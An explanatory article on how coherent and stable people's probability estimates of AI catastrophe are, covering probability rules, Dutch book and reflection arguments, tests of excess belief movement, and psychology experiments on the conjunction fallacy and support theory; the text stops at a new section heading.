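# How consistent and how stable individuals' estimates of AI catastrophe are

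## What consistency means for an AI catastrophe estimate

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability, usually given as a percentage, that a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an outcome such as human extinction. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have given such estimates in surveys, tournaments and interviews. Each estimate is a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in human extinction is about as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Unlike a car insurer's accident rate, the estimate can't be calculated by counting past cases, because there have been no AI catastrophes.

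*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom), the informal name for the estimate, as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes for humanity. It adds that people who use the term have different outcomes in mind and no standard method for reaching a number. Each person privately judges how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make such systems pursue the aims people intend, and how well governments will respond.

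Consistency in estimates of AI catastrophe can mean coherence or temporal stability. A person's estimates are coherent if they fit together under the rules of probability, and temporally stable if they change little between occasions. Someone who gives the same contradictory answers every month is stable but incoherent.

### What the number has to name

A probability applies to a claim that will turn out true or false, and "doom" is not such a claim until someone specifies the event. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that the term covers events with very different probabilities, so people who don't state which event they mean talk past each other. A commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* listed some possible meanings: an AI takeover, human extinction, human extinction due to a takeover, and the loss of all value. The more formal phrase "existential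 catastrophe" also has several possible definitions. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches to defining it, only the first of which is based on human extinction.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided the problem by publishing a separate figure for each event. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists his estimates as 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. These figures are consistent, though someone who heard 20% in one interview and 46% in another might think he was wavering. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover and the 9% for deaths from other causes,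 which leaves 15% for other irreversible failures.

An estimate also needs a stated time span. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone. One reader of King's post replied that most discussions he sees concern the next ten years or less, and that a person who expects current language models to fall short of human-level AI, and later systems to be hard to control, could give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030. Christiano's otherwise careful list is loose about time spans. Seven points of his 22% are for a takeover "some day further down the line", yet he includes the whole 22% in his ten-year total. The sum works only if nearly all the takeover risk falls within those ten years. When a reader asked, Christiano said he believed it does.

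Finally, an estimate may be conditional. Suppose a person puts 50% on anyone building AI that surpasses human abilities, 20% on extinction if that happens, and no chance on extinction from weaker AI. That person can truthfully answer "20%" or "10%", depending on whether the question assumes that such AI is built. Another reader of King's post raised the condition that speakers most often leave out, which is what people do about the risk. The chance of catastrophe might be a lot lower under effective worldwide regulation than if nobody acts.

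### Why anyone checks the answers

Weather and election forecasters measure their accuracy by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Nobody can compute this for AI catastrophe, because the event has not happened, many of the deadlines are decades away, and nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after an extinction.

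A forecaster's record on other subjects is limited evidence of how accurately they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A second knows it too but never reports anything below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better record under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone who inflates one-in-a-million risks to 1% could therefore have an excellent record on everyday events.

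Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that checks of logical coherence are especially valuable where accuracy is hard to measure and even careful judges can be erratic. They argue that both conditions hold for extreme events with probabilities judged close to zero. Similarly, the computer scientists Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems for contradictions when people cannot tell whether the systems' answers are correct.

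Passing such checks is weak evidence of accuracy. Somebody who puts extinction at 99% and its avoidance at 1% passes, and so does somebody with the figures reversed. Studies of forecasting programs built on language models have had mixed results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that more consistent programs also tended to have better Brier scores. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing contradictions. One of them, a language model without special training for the task, removed every violation measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. Neither result necessarily applies to people. Failing a check is more informative than passing one, because contradictory probabilities cannot all be correct, and we can know that without waiting for 2100.

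### Four checks on one person's answers

Mara, an invented respondent, answers seven questions in one afternoon. "Extinction" in the table means human extinction caused by AI, and "superhuman AI" means AI that outperforms people at nearly every task.

| Question | Mara's answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction before 2100 | 10% |
| No extinction before 2100 | 80% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI before 2100 | 6% |
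| Extinction before 2050 | 12% |
| Superhuman AI before 2100 | 80% |
| Extinction before 2100, given superhuman AI before 2100 | 20% |
| Both superhuman AI and extinction before 2100 | 10% |

None of these answers looks strange alone. Together they break four rules.

The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. Mara gives a 10% probability to extinction and 80% to no extinction, which leaves 10% for a third outcome that doesn't exist.

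An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. "Extinction or permanent disempowerment" includes every future with extinction, so its probability must be at least the 10% she gave to extinction, but she gave the broader event 6%. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the rule with an election, in which a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

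In a consistent set of estimates, the probability of catastrophe over a period is at least as high as the probability over any shorter period within it. Extinction before 2050 is also extinction before 2100, so someone who gives 12% for the earlier date cannot consistently give 10% for the later one. Karger and colleagues warn of the same mistake in forecasts of war, where a person may judge war in the next three years less likely than war in any one of those years.

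The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Mara gave 80% for superhuman AI and 20% for extinction given superhuman AI, which multiply to 16%, but she answered 10% for both happening. Her first answer, the probability of extinction, would also have to be at least 16%, because superhuman AI followed by extinction is one way for extinction to happen. The rule does not show which answer is mistaken, so she could raise the joint figure to 16%, or keep it at 10% and lower the conditional figure from 20% to 12.5%.

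The two rules about parts and periods are easy to satisfy by accident. A person who answers 10% for extinction before 2050, 10% for extinction before 2100 and 10% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100 breaks neither. Taken literally, those answers imply no risk of extinction between 2050 and 2100 and no chance of disempowerment without extinction before 2100, which few people who give them are likely to believe.

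Small misses are normal, and Paleka and colleagues would not discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They measure the size of a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market quoting the stated probabilities as prices. For an event at probability *p* and its negation at *q*, the profit is

−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

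which is zero when *p* and *q* sum to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the level at which they count a check as failed. Mara's 10% and 80% miss by the same ten points and give about 0.02. A gap of a given width is more serious near 0 or 100%, and many estimates of AI catastrophe are near 0.

### Why one person gives two different answers

In March, Mara puts the probability of extinction before 2100 at 10%. In June, she puts it at 20%. Whether the change counts against her depends on what happened in between.

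She may have answered two different questions. Perhaps the June interviewer asked about existential catastrophe, which for her includes permanent disempowerment. Perhaps in March she gave her independent impression, based on her own reasoning, and in June an estimate that also took other people's views into account. The date of the question matters too, because "within the next ten years" covers a different period depending on when it is asked. A change in wording alone, however, does not justify a different estimate. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr give the example of two differently worded questions about whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below half by 2035, which a consistent forecaster would answer the same way.

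She may also have learned something relevant, such as the result of an alarming safety test or an argument new to her. It would then be good for her estimate to change, and keeping it the same might be a mistake.

If a person answers the same question differently at two times and has learned nothing relevant in between, the difference is noise. Noise is variation in judgment that no relevant information explains, and occasion noise is such variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times. Karger and colleagues count excessive volatility over time as noise, which they distinguish from bias, which is systematic. A person whose answers are always twice as high as they should be is biased but may be perfectly stable. Noise is the only one of these causes that makes instability damaging, because a listener may then act on 20% instead of 10% only because of the day the interview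 took place.

When someone gives different estimates on two dates, the numbers and dates alone are not enough to explain the change. To find the cause, a researcher has to repeat the question word for word, leave little time for news between the two surveys, and ask what the respondent has read or heard since the first. But if the gap is short, people who remember their earlier number may repeat it, which would inflate test-retest reliability, the correlation between the answers the same people give on two occasions.

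### One person's answers and two groups' medians

Surveys often ask two groups differently worded questions, then compare the median (middle) answers. This comparison can reveal little about any individual, as an example with six invented people shows. A, B and C answer a question about extinction before 2100, while D, E and F answer one about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Brackets mark the answer each person would have given to the other question.

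| Respondent | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | (6%) |
| B | 10% | (15%) |
| C | 30% | (40%) |
| D | (1%) | 2% |
| E | (3%) | 5% |
| F | (12%) | 20% |

The median for extinction is 10% and the median for the wider event, which includes extinction, is 5%, even though each person would give the wider event the higher probability. The reversal comes entirely from which people were asked which question. Two groups can also have equal medians even though many of their members would contradict themselves if asked both questions, because contradictions in opposite directions can cancel out.

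Randomly assigning a large sample makes the comparison stronger because the two groups then hold nearly the same spread of opinion. If everyone were coherent, the median for the wider event could not fall far below the median for the narrower one. A clear reversal would mean that some respondents would contradict themselves if asked the two questions separately. It would not show which respondents, and they might correct the contradiction if they saw both questions together. To check individuals, researchers need several answers from each person. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters judged both short-run and long-run threats (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

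Most comparisons between groups involve no random assignment. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a Harvard event for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. They had adapted the question from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They attribute the gap to the audience having chosen to attend and differing from AI researchers in other ways, to changes in the question, which added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered bands instead of asking for a number, and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Any one of these could move a median. Because the comparison doesn't pair answers from the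 same person, the medians could differ by about 45 points even if every person in both groups were perfectly coherent.

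## Theory of rational belief at one time and over time

The best-known argument for obeying the rules that Mara broke is about betting. It comes from Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician. Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers have since disagreed about what he meant to show.

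A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee her a loss. Dutch book arguments assume that someone with 51% credence in a claim will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also gives 51% to the claim's negation. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses two cents.

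The same method works on a contradiction about AI. Suppose Mara gives 10% to human extinction caused by AI and 5% to an AI catastrophe of any kind, extinction included. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if AI causes extinction. He then buys a ticket from her for $5 that pays $100 if AI causes any catastrophe. Both prices are fair by her own estimates, but she will lose at least $5 whatever happens.

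| What happens | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Her total, with the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | $0 | −$100 | −$105 |
| Extinction | +$100 | −$100 | −$5 |

If her probabilities obeyed the rules, no set of bets at her prices could guarantee her a loss.

The contradiction in Mara's estimates doesn't depend on anyone collecting on a bet, since she still values the broader event at half as much as the narrower one. Nobody can collect after human extinction, so even a person certain of extinction might pay nothing for the first ticket, and real betting prices would be a poor measure of that person's credence. Another argument, which doesn't involve money, is that for any contradictory set of forecasts, some coherent set would have a better accuracy score however events turned out.

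### Rules for changing an estimate

The usual rule for responding to evidence is conditionalization. When a person learns that E is true, her new credence in A should equal her previous credence in A given E. Suppose Mara has repaired her answers by raising her probability of extinction before 2100 to 16%, all of it from futures with superhuman AI. If she learns only that superhuman AI will arrive by then, she should raise that probability to 20%, her existing estimate for extinction given superhuman AI.

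*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the philosopher David Lewis with a betting argument for this rule, which it states as a norm about how a person plans to update. An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* shows how the bets work. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". This person gives doom a 20% probability if it is and 10% if it isn't. But if the person does encounter a scary smart GPT-6, they will be frightened and jump to 50%.

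A bookmaker who knows this can offer to buy, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The person agrees, expecting the ticket to be worth only $20 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, the person jumps to 50% and buys the ticket back for $50, giving the bookmaker a $20 profit. He gains nothing from this deal if GPT-6 isn't scary smart, so at the start he also sells the person a $16 ticket that pays $20 if it is, a fair price at 80%. The person then loses $16 in both cases. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) works through a similar trio of bets with a sure loss of two cents.

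The bookmaker can design the bets only if he knows beforehand how the person will react, which he can't if the jump surprises everyone. The argument is therefore against planning to depart from conditionalization, or foreseeably doing so.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed a more general rule in 1984, the reflection principle. On the supposition that her credence in A will be *r* at some later time, a person's credence in A now should be *r*:

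P(A | P_later(A) = *r*) = *r*

The rule covers later changes of mind from any cause. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen defends a weaker version, which also applies to people with vague opinions. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. His example is a weather forecaster who announces on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50%, then updates the forecast overnight for the morning news. According to his manual, every possible set of overnight data will lead him to announce less than 20%. Anyone who has read the manual can tell that the evening forecast is defective without knowing anything about the weather. Similarly, someone who estimates a 5% chance of AI catastrophe today, and is sure she will estimate between 10% and 30% next year, has the wrong estimate today if next year's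 judgment will be sound.

Van Fraassen deliberately made this case without appealing to bets. He had come to think that Dutch book arguments rest on a model of decisions that may be too simple, though he still found them useful for discovering principles.

### How far an estimate can be expected to move

Reflection and conditionalization both imply the martingale property, which is that a person's estimate today equals the expected value of their estimate tomorrow. The expected value is the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it. Mara's estimate is now 16%. There is an 80% chance she will learn that superhuman AI will arrive, which would raise her estimate to 20%, and a 20% chance she will learn that it won't, which would lower it to zero. The average is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%.

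Mara can therefore predict that her estimate will probably rise. Carlsmith points out that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change, contrary to a common belief. Somebody 99% sure of an election result should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise to 100% when she reads tomorrow's newspaper. The small chance of a fall from 99% to zero balances the large chance of a one-point rise.

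The martingale property limits how likely large changes in an estimate are. Suppose a person's estimate is 10%, and it has a chance *c* of reaching 50% within some period. If we record her estimate when it first reaches 50%, or at the end of the period if it never does, the average recorded estimate must be 10%. The cases in which she reaches 50% contribute at least *c* × 50% to that average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. So *c* × 50% can be at most 10%, and *c* can be at most 20%.

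The chance that a rational estimate ever rises from *p* to *q* is at most *p*/*q*, and the chance that it ever falls from *p* to *q* is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

| Estimate today | Later estimate | Highest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% or more | 10% |
| 5% | 10% or more | 50% |
| 10% | 50% or more | 20% |
| 10% | 5% or less | 95% |
| 90% | 50% or less | 20% |

A person who puts the risk at 10% can rationally be nearly certain that her estimate will someday halve, but she can't think it will probably double. The limits are very tight for people with extreme views. Carlsmith's example is David Thorstad, a philosopher skeptical of AI risk, who once gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. Someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance that her estimate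 will ever drop to 99%.

These limits apply to how much a person should expect her own estimate to change, and they don't rule out a rise from 10% to 50% over four years. Someone whose estimate rose that much may have seen evidence she had rightly thought improbable, or the 10% may have been a poor estimate.

### Measuring whether estimates move too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the martingale property to build a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence people saw. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate, and uncertainty at an estimate *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the person updates rationally, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. She may change her estimate a lot, but on average she has to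 become more certain by a corresponding amount.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate moves from *p* to *p′*, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p′* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p′*(1 − *p′*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p′*)

Once *p* is known, the first factor on the right is fixed, and the second has an expected value of zero by the martingale property. The expected value of the product is therefore zero at every step, and so is the expected total over many steps.

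Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

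Now suppose that Mara answers 10%, 30%, 15% and 40% on four occasions.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.0400 | −0.1200 | 0.1600 |
| 30% to 15% | 0.0225 | 0.0825 | −0.0600 |
| 15% to 40% | 0.0625 | −0.1125 | 0.1750 |
| Total | 0.125 | −0.15 | 0.275 |

Her estimate has moved by 0.125, and her uncertainty has risen by 0.15 because 40% is much closer to 50% than 10% is. Her excess movement is the sum of the two, 0.275, whereas a rational person's would average zero.

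That doesn't make her irrational, because zero is only an average, and a rational person can depart from it in any given year. If the first news will either raise her estimate to 30% or rule extinction out, she has a one in three chance of going from 10% to 30%. With suitable news at the next two steps, her chance of falling to 15% can be as high as 82%, and her chance of then rising to 40% can be as high as 37.5%. The product of these three chances is about 10%, so up to one rational person in ten could follow this exact path.

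A single person's path of estimates is strong evidence of irrationality only if the movement is enormous. For a question that eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64, measured as the sum of squared changes. Mara would need more than forty swings of twenty percentage points to exceed that. Too little movement is even harder to detect in one person. A voter who expects a politician to lose only if he commits a gaffe can rationally become a little more confident after each day without one, and her squared changes will add up to almost zero.

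With many paths, accidents of this kind cancel out. Researchers can average the excess over all the changes in their data and test whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take 24 paths like Mara's.

For AI catastrophe, even thousands of paths might not be enough, because all the respondents answer about one event and read much of the same news. If an unexpected breakthrough frightens them all, they will all show excess movement in the same year, however rational they are. Augenblick and Rabin allow for shared news in their statistics, but they had nearly 300 events to work with. A panel would need to ask many AI questions that don't all depend on the same developments.

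The test also combines steady drift with back-and-forth swings. If Mara had gone straight from 10% to 40%, her excess would have been 0.24, so moving through 30% and 15% accounts for only 0.035 of the 0.275. Many people start below 50% on AI catastrophe, and for them any general rise in worry counts as excess movement. A researcher studying instability would have to report drift and swings separately.

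Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement on average than rational updating would produce. Some forecasters consistently showed more excess movement than others. Among those who made an above-average number of assessments, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second. Random error in the reported numbers also produces excess movement, but to explain this result it would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for an estimate near 50%, which they considered implausible. They add that if people's real beliefs fluctuated at random by that much, the fluctuation would itself be irrational.

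Other studies suggest that the excess depends on the subject and on the strength of the evidence. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was more than five times the average fall in uncertainty. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, people would change their estimates too much after minor product releases and too little after a decisive result. Nobody seems to have published a movement test of AI forecasts, though a brief search could easily miss one.

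### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith's essay describes a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a company releases a much better AI model, people who had not worried about AI risk start to worry, even though they had expected models to improve. He argues that if they can foresee this reaction, they should already be more worried.

He attributes the pattern to a difference between explicit beliefs and gut reactions. A distant danger feels abstract, so a person asked about it today gives a low number, even for a future in which the danger is close. In the GPT-6 example, a person who sees an 80% chance that the model will be scary smart, and puts doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, gets 18% overall. If they replace the 20% with the 50% they would actually feel on encountering a scary smart model, the overall figure becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.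 The two calculations differ only in how well the person anticipates their own reaction.

Carlsmith includes his own estimate among the mistakes. In a 2021 report he put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outperformed humans in science, strategy and persuasion. Soon after the report came out, he more than doubled his 5% estimate. In 2021 he should have thought such a large rise less than 50% likely, and he is unsure whether the evidence he saw in between justified it. He prefers the explanation that the 5% was simply wrong. The arithmetic gives this some support. Even certainty that advanced AI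 was coming by 2070 would have raised the 5% only to about 8%, so a change in his timelines alone couldn't have doubled his estimate.

Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried later without raising their estimates now. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. She expects to see no sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable is in a similar position, provided that evidence that it is coming arrives before evidence about how dangerous it is. But the passenger can foresee a rise of only two percentage points,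 so the example doesn't explain a jump to 50% when she sees no sign.

### Which swings can be excused

People also change their estimates by thinking. Conditionalization assumes that a person has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, which nobody has done. Carlsmith noticed that his 5% implied 8% without any news about AI, and a person who discovers a contradiction or a flaw in an argument should change her number too. This excuses a change that has an identifiable argument behind it, but not a rise on Monday and a fall on Thursday with the same arguments in mind. And if she trusts her own reasoning and expects an hour's thought to raise her estimate, she already has a reason to raise it.

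A new scenario causes a different problem. A person can't conditionalize on something she had never conceived of, because she had no earlier probability for it or for catastrophe given it. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorems for conditionalization need substantial assumptions about which evidence a person might acquire. A large jump after first hearing of a plausible route to catastrophe, or of a plausible safeguard, can therefore be reasonable. She can still leave room for possibilities she hasn't thought of, and if three new scenarios in a row have raised her estimate, she has some reason to expect a fourth.

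The most debated exception arises when people expect their future judgment to be distorted. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would corrupt his judgment, and he had no reason to adopt beforehand the opinions he would form while listening. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but shouldn't raise her estimate while she is still at home. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) notes that David Christensen and others had attacked van Fraassen's principle for its unpalatable consequences. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that, as a rule about deferring to one's future self, the principle doesn't apply to people who reason imperfectly. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the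 original principle as concerning learning, or favorable changes of belief in general.

That leaves a lot of discretion, since a person can call any unwelcome future estimate a distortion. But if she keeps her estimate at 5% today because she expects to panic at the next model, she can't offer the 30% she gives after its release as her considered view. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He applies this in both directions, so if he is less scared when advanced AI arrives, he will count that as evidence that his present fear was excessive.

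Day-to-day swings are the hardest to justify. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the story of AI systems conspiring to seize power sounds implausibly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that the part they focus on changes from day to day. This would explain the swings but not justify them. Suppose someone says 5% on half of her days and 35% on the other half, and learns nothing in between. On any day, her expected answer on a random later day is 20%. Neither of her answers matches that expectation, so both violate the martingale property, unless she regards one of the two moods as a distortion.

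The theory also fits poorly with numbers that people make up on the spot. Carlsmith imagines someone who, pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the limits above, she should have given that change at most a one in ten billion chance. But she had no settled belief to update and was only trying out very small numbers. He thinks people debating AI doom should use more serious numbers than this, but he doesn't want them to defend an old figure merely because they once gave it. Someone who once gave Thorstad's 0.00002% and now thinks 20% is right should say 20%, even if the old estimate implied less than a one in a million chance of so large a change.

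## Laboratory experiments on contradictory probabilities

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people for several related probabilities and checked the answers against rules like those Mara broke. Contradictions are common, even among experts answering questions about their own field. The questions were about topics such as a stranger's job, a patient's symptoms, the weather, and relations between countries. None was about AI, so applying the results to estimates of AI catastrophe is an inference.

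### Judging two things more likely than one

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictitious woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she majored in philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

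Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller and use that resemblance to estimate a probability. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

Some of the undergraduates might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answers would not be contradictory. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reworded the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the second statement as more likely. They also tried a task that didn't mention probability. Students could win $25 by choosing a sequence of colors that came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with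 an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does too, but it has a higher share of green, and 65% of those playing for real money chose it.

Medical expertise didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. The list included partial paralysis both by itself and together with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination above the unlikely symptom by itself. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood that a patient with one symptom could also have others, so they hadn't misread the task.

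The format of the question strongly affects how often people commit the fallacy. In the heart attack problems below, students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| Task | Who answered | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, choice between two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda, choice between two $10 bets | 60 students | 56% |
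| Linda, rating scale | 64 graduate students trained in statistics | 36% |
| Heart attacks, as a percentage of the men | 147 students | 65% |
| Heart attacks, as a number out of 100 men | 117 students | 25% |
| Heart attacks out of 100, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 360 students | 11% |

Counting people seems to make it easier to see that one group includes the other. An interviewer asking about AI catastrophe can't give respondents a hundred cases to count, but can still ask about the wider and the narrower event side by side.

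The experiment closest to forecasting AI catastrophe involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean, an average suited to numbers that differ by large factors, was 0.14% for the suspension and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the narrower event of a suspension and an invasion together.

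Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, and perhaps few would have if they had seen both. The first group may also not have considered that an invasion could lead to a diplomatic break, in which case their estimates were too low. If people judge AI catastrophe in the same way, their answers will depend partly on which scenarios the interviewer mentions.

### Splitting an event into parts

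A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge such trees for a car that fails to start, using versions with four to eight branches. They found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing from a tree. People also thought a problem more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, while adding detail had only small effects.

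Suppose, for example, that a complete tree has five equally likely branches, one of them labeled "all other problems". If a researcher deletes two of the named branches, "all other problems" should rise from 20% to 60% to cover the missing 40%. Someone who raises it only to 25% has accounted for just 5 of those 40 percentage points. A list of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe also leaves out an unknown number of causes, so a person who adds up the listed risks may leave too little probability for the rest.

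Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total support:

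P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Unpacking a description means listing some of the things it includes. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" describes the same event as "death due to an accident", but people usually judge the event more probable when given the longer description, because it brings particular deaths to mind.

For example, suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 for Mara and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, so she answers 10%. If an interviewer instead asks about "a takeover by AI, a pandemic designed with AI, a war started by AI, or any other AI catastrophe", the support might rise to 1.5, and she would answer 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. If the interviewer instead unpacks the alternative by listing ways people could avoid a catastrophe, the support for "no AI catastrophe" might rise from 9 to 13.5, and she would answer 1/14.5,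 or about 7%. Both changes are framing effects because the event is the same each time. A chain of steps that must all happen is a different case, and writers on AI risk dispute whether such chains push estimates too low.

Support theory predicts subadditivity, meaning that people judge the parts of an event to be more probable in total than the whole. It also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them sum to 1. *Support Theory* reports experimental evidence for both predictions. The theory doesn't explain why Mara's 10% for extinction and 80% for no extinction sum to only 90%.

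People might also raise their estimates because they take the researcher's list as a hint about what is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler let the final digit of each person's phone number pick a number of children, then asked what share of couples have a family of that size. A phone number gives no hint about family size, yet the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Different people judged different digits, so this result does not show that any individual's estimates were inconsistent.

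David Mandel (2005), in *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?*, extended this work to a danger that people can't judge from personal experience. Describing an attack by its subtypes raised people's assessment of the risk. Terrorism is much more familiar than AI catastrophe, though, because people have heard of real attacks.

### Scoring a person's consistency

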